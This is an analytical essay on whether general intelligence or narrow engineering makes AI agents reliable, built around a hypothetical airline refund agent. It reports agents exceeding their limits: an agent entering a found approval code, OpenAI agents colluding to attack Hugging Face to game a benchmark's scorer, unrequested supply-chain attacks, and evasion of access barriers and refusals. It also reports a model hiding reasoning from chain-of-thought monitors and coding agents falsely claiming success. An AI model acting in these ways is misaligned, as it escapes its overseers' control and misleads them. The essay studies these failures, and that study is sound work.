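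At the airline, a checklist reminds a tired clerk to verify the passenger's identity before paying. A second clerk who has to sign off on the refund can catch a wrong amount, but how often she does depends on how carefully she checks. Suppose clerks get 2 per cent of large refunds wrong. A second clerk who catches nine errors in ten cuts the error rate to 0.2 per cent, but one who is no more attentive than Anthropic's testers cuts it only to 1.7 per cent. The second clerk will probably catch more errors if she works out the refund before she sees the first clerk's figure.

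Engineers use much more elaborate versions of these methods. One team built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The team couldn't fully test the component there beforehand, but it worked the first time. Teams on such projects inspect each part as they assemble it and investigate near misses as well as failures.

Procedures can make up for people's lapses, but that doesn't show they can replace general intelligence. A clerk who gets the hospital claim can see that the checklist doesn't fit it and ask a supervisor. The airline relies on her to do this, even though no written procedure mentions it.

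### Recognising the edge of the domain

An operating domain protects the airline only if something detects when a request falls outside it. The University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems requires evidence that a vehicle detects when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. Supporters of the general-intelligence view can argue that this detection is the hard part, because a system may need the same broad understanding to recognize a situation it can't handle as it would need to handle it.

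Waymo's failures partly support this. The San Antonio car detected the water but didn't stop for it. In Atlanta, one car tried to pull over, apparently to reach a safe state, but the spot was flooded. A person who knows what deep water does to a car could make the same mistakes, but would be more likely to recognise them in time.

The argument is much weaker where software can check the boundary. A car can use a map to stay off freeways without understanding roadworks, and Waymo fell back on this rule in November. The refund agent doesn't need to understand insolvency if the harness rejects every ticket that the airline didn't sell. Engineers can choose a boundary that is easy to check, but it will usually exclude many cases that the agent could have handled.

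Even an easy boundary misses facts that aren't in the records, such as a court order freezing a ticket during a divorce. A detector that flags unusual messages might help if the passenger mentions the divorce, but it will also flag harmless ones, such as a refund request written in verse. If she doesn't mention it, a clerk with general intelligence would miss it too. The objection is strongest when the message contains a clue, but only someone who understands the message would see that the clue matters.

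People who think about much more powerful AI disagree on the same question. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers could succeed by adopting safety practices common in other engineering fields. A year later he called for a written specification of how AI should behave. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for each area of use.

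A safety researcher who had worked as a physicist alongside engineers of this kind replied that their methods start from exact knowledge of what a device should do and where it will operate. For example, a sensor must report a quantity at a set interval of milliseconds, with noise below a stated limit. The engineers can predict its behaviour from its parts and check the predictions against detailed measurements. But nobody could have written such a specification for Jeff Bezos in 1994, because the cloud computing business that Amazon later built did not yet exist. An AGI that founded and ran companies would be valuable because it would do things nobody had specified.

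The researcher still considered such engineering practices the minimum anyone would need before releasing an AGI. He hoped that a specification might one day cover the AGI's motives instead of its individual actions. He doubted that a long list of prohibitions would help, because a clever system could exploit loopholes in their wording, and a system that reliably followed their spirit wouldn't need a long list.

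One reader countered that robust engineering could still help a lot with narrow tasks, for example by making a single run of a language model succeed 99.99 per cent of the time. The researcher compared this to a car that is 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might almost always fail at high speed in cold rain. He was willing to believe that language models could become very reliable in specific situations, but pointed out that people still find ways to make them misbehave in strange ones.

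Much of this disagreement disappears once the agent has a fixed job. An airline can write Achiam's specification for handling its own cancelled flights, though not for everything a passenger might ask. It can then test the agent on real requests and release it gradually while the possible losses are small. But the reply also applies to the narrow job if conditions change after testing, as they did when the imaginary airline bought its rival.

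### What the limits cost

In November 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways throughout the United States while it worked on a remedy, and the recall covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The cars still run on surface streets, but losing freeways in a state like California could change the routes, length and cost of rides compared with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo had started offering freeway rides in the state only a year earlier. It had already paused service in five cities because of the floods in May, The Next Web reported. Keeping cars off the road during a storm makes them safe, but it doesn't help customers who need a ride then.

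Limits on software agents can be just as expensive, as the drop in completed banking tasks under CaMeL's policies showed.

People also have to do the work that the agent refuses. Waymo still puts specialists behind the wheel when it tests freeway driving, and keeps remote staff for cars that signal for help. At the airline, if a claim takes a clerk 15 minutes, 1,000 claims take 250 hours without an agent and 50 hours with the gate. Clerks spend 30 of those 50 hours on the 120 claims that the agent would have settled correctly. The airline saves 200 hours and accepts 20 wrong payments. To reduce wrong payments, it can build a better gate or pay for more of the clerks' time.

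## Agents that are able but do not keep to their instructions

Suppose the refund agent receives a valid claim for $900, above its $500 limit, and the payment tool returns an instruction to pass the claim to a clerk. The agent instead finds a supervisor's approval code in the notes on an old booking, enters it and pays. The passenger gets the right amount on the right card, so a test that checks only the final payment would count this as a success. The agent understood the claim and used its tools well but ignored the limit.

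*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) separates two ways a trained system can fail when conditions change. Training selects a system that performs well in the training conditions, so it will probably behave as its designers want there. Under new conditions, it may lose its skill, or keep its skill and use it for something the designers didn't want. Robustness of capability is how well the skill survives the change, and robustness of goals is how well the intended purpose does. An agent that applies the wrong fare rules after a merger has a capability problem, while the agent with the approval code has a goal problem.

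Both sides of the dispute over reliable agents can miss this distinction. Someone who asks only whether an agent can handle unfamiliar claims, or only whether it handles them consistently, would find nothing wrong with an agent that uses the code every time and so has a perfect outcome consistency of 1.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game with levels generated by a program. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

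The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. But running to the right earned the same reward on every training level and was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The first is that the agent is pursuing some goal:

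p_agt(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

Here R is a possible goal, η(R) is how plausible that goal was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent pursuing R would take this path. A similar sum, p_dev(τ), covers mechanical processes that have no goal. If the agent earns little reward but p_agt is higher than p_dev on average, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that wanders and falls into lava also earns little, but no goal explains its path especially well.

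Researchers can only infer which goal such an agent pursues. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall rather than just moving right, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour the idea that it was just moving right. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training hadn't indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was wrong only if the designers had wanted lines.

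A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests. Similarly, if clerks had correctly settled every case they closed in the training data, a refund agent might learn to close cases rather than to settle them correctly.

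In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the experimenters knew which two goals their training had confused. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly without reward information about the changed levels, though it continued to learn in them. An airline can't vary a coincidence in training that nobody has noticed, and its agent may first encounter the change while handling real claims.

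### Overstepping in 2026

Designers can tell a language-model agent in words what they want, which they couldn't do with the CoinRun agent. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents ignored such instructions during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

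The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. The instructions clearly ruled out other methods, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

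Most wanted to know how the test would score them. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI did not check this, so an agent could have cheated without attacking anyone.

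Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, then concluded, "We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One agent declined to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one.

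One weakness of these findings is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives its actions.

In September, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become less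 likely to stop before finishing a task. Neither account gives a failure rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a related result about the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the day the news broke. In a simulation, the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the task. The Next Web reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, and the test touched no real systems.

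### Evidence that newer models overstep less

OpenAI's own comparisons of the same two models mostly show the opposite. Every row of this table except the last comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an access error or similar barrier | 64% | 19% |
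| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed an unrequested attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. It built the first two after finishing Astra's training, which makes it less likely that the model had learned to pass them. The improvement also fits the fall in rule-breaking on τ-bench.

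However, OpenAI acknowledges that a rate of zero in a few settings does not show that Astra will respect every limit, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the system card also describes outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks and created fake identities. OpenAI left these out of its launch announcement.

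OpenAI also simulated the use of Astra on its employees' coding tasks and found about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with Sol. It identified misbehaviour by reading each model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect.

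### Separating ability from inclination

A model may complete more unauthorised attacks because it is more inclined to attack, or because it is a better hacker. The chance of a completed overstep has three parts:

P(completed) = P(notices a way) × P(tries it, having noticed) × P(succeeds, having tried)

Only the middle term measures a model's inclination to attack. Suppose that both models tried to attack in 40 per cent of AISI's runs, and that Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent. Their rates of completed attacks would be close to the reported ones, even though they were equally inclined to attack. Similar rates would result if both models succeeded in 73 per cent of their attempts, but Astra tried in 40 per cent of runs and Sol in only about 9 per cent. Astra would then be much more inclined to attack than Sol.

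Greater ability can also reduce overstepping, because a model that can do a task properly has less reason to cheat. But this doesn't explain why Astra didn't cheat on the very hard hacking tasks, since it solved only 1.3 per cent of them legitimately. In the test with access errors, a more capable model should have found more ways around the barrier. The fall from 64 to 19 per cent is therefore good evidence that Astra was less inclined to try, unless it recognised the test.

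OpenAI and AISI could both be right. Astra may be less likely to ignore a barrier but better at completing an attack once it starts one. Its inclination to ignore barriers may also depend on the situation, in which case no single number describes it.

A fair comparison would give both models the same task, instructions, harness, permissions, time and safeguards. The shortcut would be equally obvious and easy for both, and neither could complete the task without it. For example, an airline could put an approval code where both models will read it, give them a claim above their approval limit, and record whether each enters the code. Entering it takes one tool call, so skill would hardly matter. The testers should count attempts as well as successes, and make the case look like ordinary work.

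Such a test would separate an agent's inclination to break rules from its ability to do so, but only for easy shortcuts. The airline also needs to know how often the agent succeeds in breaking rules with the airline's own harness and claims, because a very capable agent that rarely tries could do more damage than a clumsy one that tries often.

A commenter on Mikulik's post proposes measuring the other dimension, robustness of capability, separately. Researchers would infer the goal that best fits an agent's behaviour in new conditions, then train another system from scratch to pursue that goal equally well. The number of training steps this took would indicate how much skill the original agent had kept. The method depends on inferring the right goal, and as the CoinRun agent showed, more than one goal can fit the same behaviour.

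### Whether the agents misunderstood

Supporters of the general-intelligence view can argue that an agent oversteps because it doesn't understand what people want. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. When it gave Sol explicit rules about asking for confirmation, the rate of bad outcomes in workplace software fell by more than half.

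Unclear instructions may also have contributed to the incident in AISI's July tests, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

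The attack on Hugging Face is much harder to explain this way. Those agents had clear instructions, and many of them wrote that they were going beyond their task. Someone could reply that they recognised the rule without understanding why it mattered. But if "understanding" includes caring about the rule, supporters of the general-intelligence view need a further argument that general intelligence would make an agent care, since a clerk can understand the airline's approval limits very well and still embezzle from it.

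### Whether better engineering would prevent it

Supporters of narrow robustness can blame these agents' training and testing. ExploitGym gave many of them impossible tasks. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. AISI admitted that its choices had partly enabled the agents' actions in its July tests. Willison found those actions unsurprising because AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled safeguards against hacking.

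The remedy depends on which part of the training went wrong. In CoinRun, the designers rewarded the right thing but the agent learned something else, and the remedy was to vary the levels. The ExploitGym agents tried to get a passing score, which may be what their earlier training had rewarded. If so, the designers should change the reward. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced it.

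OpenAI treated the incident partly as an engineering failure. It paused some training for two weeks, improved the isolation and monitoring of its agents, and strengthened their alignment training, according to its *Path to Astra*. Astra's results suggest that training can make agents overstep much less often.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows how easily the improvement can be lost. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI believes the behaviour in its July tests arose because an agent persistently pursued its assigned goal. Users also want agents to persist rather than stop at the first obstacle. Jain said it is still hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its scope.

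Permission limits can reduce the damage without changing what an agent pursues, but they may not hold. OpenAI had intended its agents to be isolated in July as well. Monitoring also takes time to work. When another OpenAI agent got past a network restriction on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

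### A property of its own

The evidence fits best with the view that adherence to instructions is separate from general ability and that training can improve or damage it. OpenAI reported less overstepping in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, then more in GPT-6.1 Astra, although it described each model as more capable than the one before. If general ability alone determined whether agents kept to their instructions, the trend should not have reversed. Three models from one company are a small sample, and OpenAI may not have used identical tests. But AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat, so the problem is not confined to one model.

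This suggests that general intelligence is not enough to make an agent reliable, though it may be necessary. Engineers may still be able to make an agent keep to its instructions in a particular job, but they would have to test for this directly.

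## Tests that would tell the two views apart

Both views could be true as stated, because one is about open-ended work and the other about specified tasks. For an airline, the disagreement that matters is over how far engineering can expand the range of tasks an agent handles, and whether going further requires a more capable model.

According to the general-intelligence view, an agent needs general intelligence to be reliable at open-ended work. Suppose researchers plot many agents on a chart, with general capability on the horizontal axis and reliability at open-ended work on the vertical axis. If the view is right, the top left corner should be empty, because no agent there would have the capability its reliability requires. An upward trend wouldn't prove the view, because other things improve along with capability. Capable but unreliable agents, in the bottom right corner, are evidence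 only against the idea that general intelligence is sufficient.

The narrow-robustness view predicts that engineers can move an agent up such a chart without moving it to the right, at least if its proponents measure reliability at a stated job. Five tests could show how far engineers can do this.

| Test | Result favouring the general-intelligence view | Result favouring the narrow-robustness view |
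|---|---|---|
| Compare reliability with capability across models | Capability predicts reliability at open-ended work, with little left over | Equally capable models differ in reliability, and the same differences appear on new tasks |
| Change only the harness | Reliability at open-ended work barely changes | A better harness makes up for a weaker model |
| Harden an agent, then surprise it | The gains vanish under changes the engineers never saw | Most of the gains carry over within the same job |
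| Widen the job in steps | Reliability collapses at some point, and only a more capable model helps | Engineers can restore reliability after each step at a steady cost |
| Compare a specialist with a generalist | The generalist is more reliable even within the specialist's job | The specialist is at least as reliable within its job and hands over other cases |

An agent that can do the work but ignores its instructions would make the results of all five tests hard to interpret, so testers should record ignored instructions separately from wrong answers.

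### Comparing reliability with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a method for this test. They suspected that many benchmarks sold as measures of AI safety really measure general capability. They collected models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. A model's capability score is

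capability score = sum over benchmarks j of w_j × z_j

where z_j is its rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight. For 26 chat models, this one number captured 71 per cent of the variation. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100 per cent if the order is identical and −100 per cent if it is reversed.

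| Safety benchmark (higher scores are safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations | 82% |
| Answering a fixed set of trick questions | 82% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that another model refined | −43% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its maker's rules. If an airline had tested models for gullibility with the trick questions, it would have concluded that greater capability eliminates gullibility. If it had used jailbreaks instead, it would have found more capable models slightly easier to manipulate. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones resist attacks much better. Still, the results show that as models become more capable, they can get better at knowing the rules but worse at following them.

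The choice of metric also matters. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 96 per cent between language models' accuracy and their Brier scores, the measure of predictability in the Princeton study. The correlation was only 20 per cent for calibration error. The Brier score, before the Princeton group subtracts it from 1, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

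Here c is the model's stated confidence and a is its accuracy on answers given with that confidence. The first part is calibration error. The second part shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, so a regression on capability should use calibration error alone.

A single capability score makes sense only if different abilities rise together, and in language models they mostly do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one general factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, including four of professional or agentic work, such as customer service. To predict a configuration's score on one of those four, he averaged its scores on the other 11 benchmarks. The average explained 77 per cent of the variation,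 and three factors explained 81 per cent.

The general factor may be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, though the later group had only four models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a single scale, discusses an analysis that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness" (strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics).

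All these studies measure accuracy. *AgentPerturb* (2026) comes closest to testing reliability in this way. It compares ten models' scores on a public capability index with the share of performance they lose when researchers perturb their interactions. More capable models tended to lose less, and on average the three most capable lost less than half as much as the others. But the overall link was weak and not statistically significant. With ten models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

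The same study found large differences in robustness between models of similar capability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the index, but one lost more than ten times as much performance as the other on one benchmark. This seems to favour the narrow-robustness view, but the ten models' rankings on the study's two benchmarks were almost unrelated. If robustness were a stable property of a model, the rankings should have been similar. The differences could be noise, or robustness could depend on the job.

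The main confound is release date, which explains about half the variation in Zhu's general factor. Newer models are more capable, but their makers may also have trained them specifically to follow rules or cope with faults, so anything that improves over time will seem to depend on capability. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models released within a few months of each other.

Luck can also create a false link. Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 80 per cent both before and after passengers reword their requests, but it happens to score 85 per cent in the first test. It will look more capable than it is, and it will also appear to lose five points from the rewording. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) gives a formula for the slope researchers will find, on average, if they compare a change in score with the starting score:

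measured slope = λβ − (1 − λ)

β is the true slope, and λ is the share of the variation in starting scores that reflects real differences between models. If λ is 0.8 and capability has no effect, the measured slope will be −0.2, as if more capable agents were more fragile. Measuring capability on separate tasks removes this false slope, though noise can still hide a real one.

A noisy capability score also leaves more variation unexplained, which could be mistaken for support for the narrow-robustness view. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured three abilities in six models, with nine test items for each. The two halves of the planning test agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. The reliability of the tool coordination test was −2.1, so its score was useless for comparing models. Researchers should therefore check whether a model that is unusually reliable for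 its capability is also unusually reliable on a fresh set of tasks.

### Changing only the harness

The airline could test a strong and a weak model, each with a basic harness and with a full one that includes memory, checks and retries. All four combinations would handle the same new requests, several times each. The most informative comparison is between the weak model in the full harness and the strong model in the basic one.

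GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, where it carried forward only the notes it selected. The same model scored 99.9 per cent in a harness that also condensed long conversations, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

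However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent in the standard harness, so the newer model added 55 points before the better harness added another 37. TNW points out that many reports compared 7.8 with 99.9, which mixed the two effects. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of turning on the same two features. Tripling Sol's 7.8 per cent would give about 23 per cent, still far below Astra's score in the standard harness. OpenAI may have used different puzzles, but on these figures the better harness didn't make up for the weaker model.

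Supporters of the general-intelligence view can reasonably say that Astra already had the ability but couldn't show it until the harness changed. Supporters of the narrow-robustness view can reply that an airline needs an agent that shows the ability in practice, whatever prevented it before. The scores don't settle the dispute about reliability because they measure success at puzzles, not consistency or harm.

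One confound is that engineers may have built their own knowledge of likely claims into the harness, so the test requests should come from people who haven't seen the harness.

A harness may also suit one model and not another. In *AgentSWE*, a study of coding agents by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 out of 100 on one task in the Codex harness and 42.8 in OpenCode. On a different task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18 in Codex and zero in OpenCode. The researchers ran each combination only once. When they ran Sol in Codex three times on another task, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5, so a single run can't show which harness is better.

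*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a more informative design. It analyses 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks, and estimates how much of the variation comes from the models, harnesses, benchmarks, tasks and particular combinations of them. If a harness helps every model equally, it doesn't change their ranking. If it favours some models, testers need to add more harnesses, because adding tasks in the same harness won't correct the ranking.

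### Surprising an agent after hardening it

For this test, the airline gives its engineers a list of changes, such as typos, timeouts and new date formats, and a month to prepare the agent for them. It then freezes the agent. A separate team tests it on the listed changes and on some it kept secret, such as a booking system that returns two records for one ticket. The share of the improvement that carries over is

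transfer = gain under unseen changes / gain under listed changes

Suppose accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent under the listed changes and from 60 to 70 per cent under the unseen changes. The transfer is one third, because the gain is 10 points on the unseen changes and 30 on the listed ones. The main confound is that the unseen changes may be harder, so the team also has to test the original agent on both sets.

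Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, with coding agents as the engineers. They wrote 25 assignments, each to build an agent, add features to an existing one, or improve an agent's benchmark score. For the first two kinds, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases. After it finished, the researchers froze its work and tested the resulting agent on six new cases.

Eleven agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One of them had the two examples written into its code. The best coding agent averaged only 19.1 when building new agents, and the best two averaged 31.6 when adding features.

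The drop from 90 to 9.9 exaggerates the failure to generalise. The new cases covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out, so they tested whether the coding agent had built everything it was asked for. Also, 58 per cent of the test runs that the researchers traced failed basic checks, nearly all because the new agent crashed or ran out of time. More time helped only partly. With a time limit two and a half times as long, no run timed out, but scores still averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the new cases.

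The assignments to improve an existing agent are a fairer test, because the examples and new cases came from the same pool. The agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples but only 1.8 on the new cases, a transfer ratio of 0.14. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed most clearly. It wrote fixed procedures for the kinds of task it had seen and used keywords to choose between them. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the examples but lost 15.1 on the new cases.

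On two tasks, giving two examples instead of none raised the average score by about 30 points, but giving four instead of two didn't help further. The score barely changed on one task and fell from 33.5 to 15.2 on the other. There were only three attempts at each setting, so some of this could be chance.

The results weakly favour the general-intelligence view, because human engineers who know the trade might prepare an agent better than a coding agent does, and the study didn't include GPT-6 Astra. The results are stronger evidence about how to buy an agent. In nine of the 61 final reports that the researchers checked, the coding agent claimed success that its own records contradicted, so an airline should test agents on its own secret cases instead of relying on a supplier's examples or account of the work.

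### Widening the job in steps

The airline could begin with refunds for its own cancelled flights, then add long delays, partner airlines, travel agencies and anything else a passenger might call a refund. At each step, the engineers would get a fixed amount of time to adapt the agent before it faced new requests. The airline would record how often the agent succeeds on every attempt, how many claims it hands to clerks, and how much work the engineers did. It has to count the claims handed to clerks because an agent can stay reliable by settling fewer and fewer claims itself.

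The engineering time each step takes may be the most revealing measurement. If each step takes about four weeks, the engineers can keep widening the job. If the steps take 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks, the general-intelligence view will be right in practice, even though no single step is impossible. The airline should repeat the later steps with a more capable model to see whether they take less engineering.

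Wider jobs also tend to be harder, which is the main confound. An agent may fail on travel agency claims because they take more steps, not because they are unfamiliar. To control for difficulty, the airline could time its clerks on the same requests, then compare the agent's results on familiar and unfamiliar claims that take the clerks about the same time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* contains some evidence that difficulty and openness have different effects. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the three difficulty levels of the GAIA benchmark, accuracy fell on harder questions, but robustness showed no systematic relationship with difficulty. This makes it less likely that difficulty alone explains why reliability improved less on GAIA than on the airline tasks, though the two benchmarks test different kinds of work.

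*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) offers a useful way to record where an agent fails. Each model attempts a task four times. The ceiling is the share of tasks it can do at least once, and the floor is the share it does every time. A falling ceiling means that the model has lost the ability to do some tasks, while a falling floor under a steady ceiling means that it has become less consistent. The study compared two versions of its tasks, called the "twin" and the "compound". All 13 models had a lower ceiling on the compound version, so the models had not only become less consistent. If an airline saw the ceiling fall as it widened its agent's job, retries and voting would not be enough, because they can't produce an answer the model never reaches.

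### Comparing a specialist with a generalist

The specialist could be a small model trained on the airline's past refunds, and the generalist could be the most capable model available, with the airline's rules in its instructions. Both would use the same harness and be tested on ordinary claims, unusual claims within the job, and claims outside it. The specialist doesn't need to solve claims outside the job, because the right response is to hand them over.

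The unusual claims matter most. For example, a court may have frozen a ticket as part of a divorce. If the generalist notices this and the specialist pays the claim, broad knowledge has improved reliability in a narrow job. If both catch the problem or both miss it, the airline has no reason to pay for the broader model.

The main confound is where the specialist gets its ability. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, and even a small language model's training text usually covers much more than refunds. A reliable specialist might therefore show that an airline can run an agent without general intelligence, but not that developers could have built it without a more general model. To test this, researchers could compare a specialist trained on a larger model's output with one trained only on the airline's records.

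Existing comparisons are less direct. Within most of its domain, Waymo's specialist driving system has a better injury record than human drivers, who are generalists. But KataGo's losses to a weak opponent show that a specialist can fail badly at its only task. The consistency of smaller models in the Princeton study doesn't help tell the two views apart, because those models are also generalists.

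### How many runs a claim needs

An airline that wants to show 99.9 per cent reliability needs a surprisingly large test. If an agent's true failure rate is f and its runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper bound on f, with 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which that chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the airline can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the airline would need roughly 4,700 runs to make the same claim. If software can't grade the results and a clerk needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking 3,000 runs takes 750 hours.

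The Princeton group planned 130 runs, five for each of 26 airline tasks. Even if an agent had succeeded in every run, and the runs had been independent, the results would have shown only that it was at least 97.7 per cent reliable.

Repeated runs of the same task support an even weaker claim, because they aren't independent samples of what passengers ask. If an agent can handle a particular claim, it will probably do so again, and the repeat reveals little about other claims. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs that a test is worth is

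effective runs = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tasks, k is the number of runs of each, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 26 tasks and five runs each, a correlation of 0.5 makes the 130 runs worth about 43, enough to show roughly 93 per cent reliability. If runs of the same task always agree, they are worth only 26, enough to show about 89 per cent. The more consistent an agent is, the less each repeat adds. Repeats are still necessary to measure consistency, but an airline that wants to estimate the failure rate should spend most of its budget on different claims.

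These bounds apply only to requests like those in the sample. For a stated job, the airline can draw 3,000 claims at random from its records. It has no comparable set of requests to sample for open-ended work or for attackers, so in those cases a test can show that an agent is unreliable but not that it is reliable.

### What current benchmarks can test

No current benchmark in this table covers all five tests, but each could serve at least one.

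| Benchmark | Recent result | Most useful for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Changing only the harness | Closed puzzles, with no harm from a wrong action |
| AgentSWE | Best averages: 19.1 out of 100 for new agents, 31.6 for added features | Surprising a hardened agent | Coding agents do the engineering |
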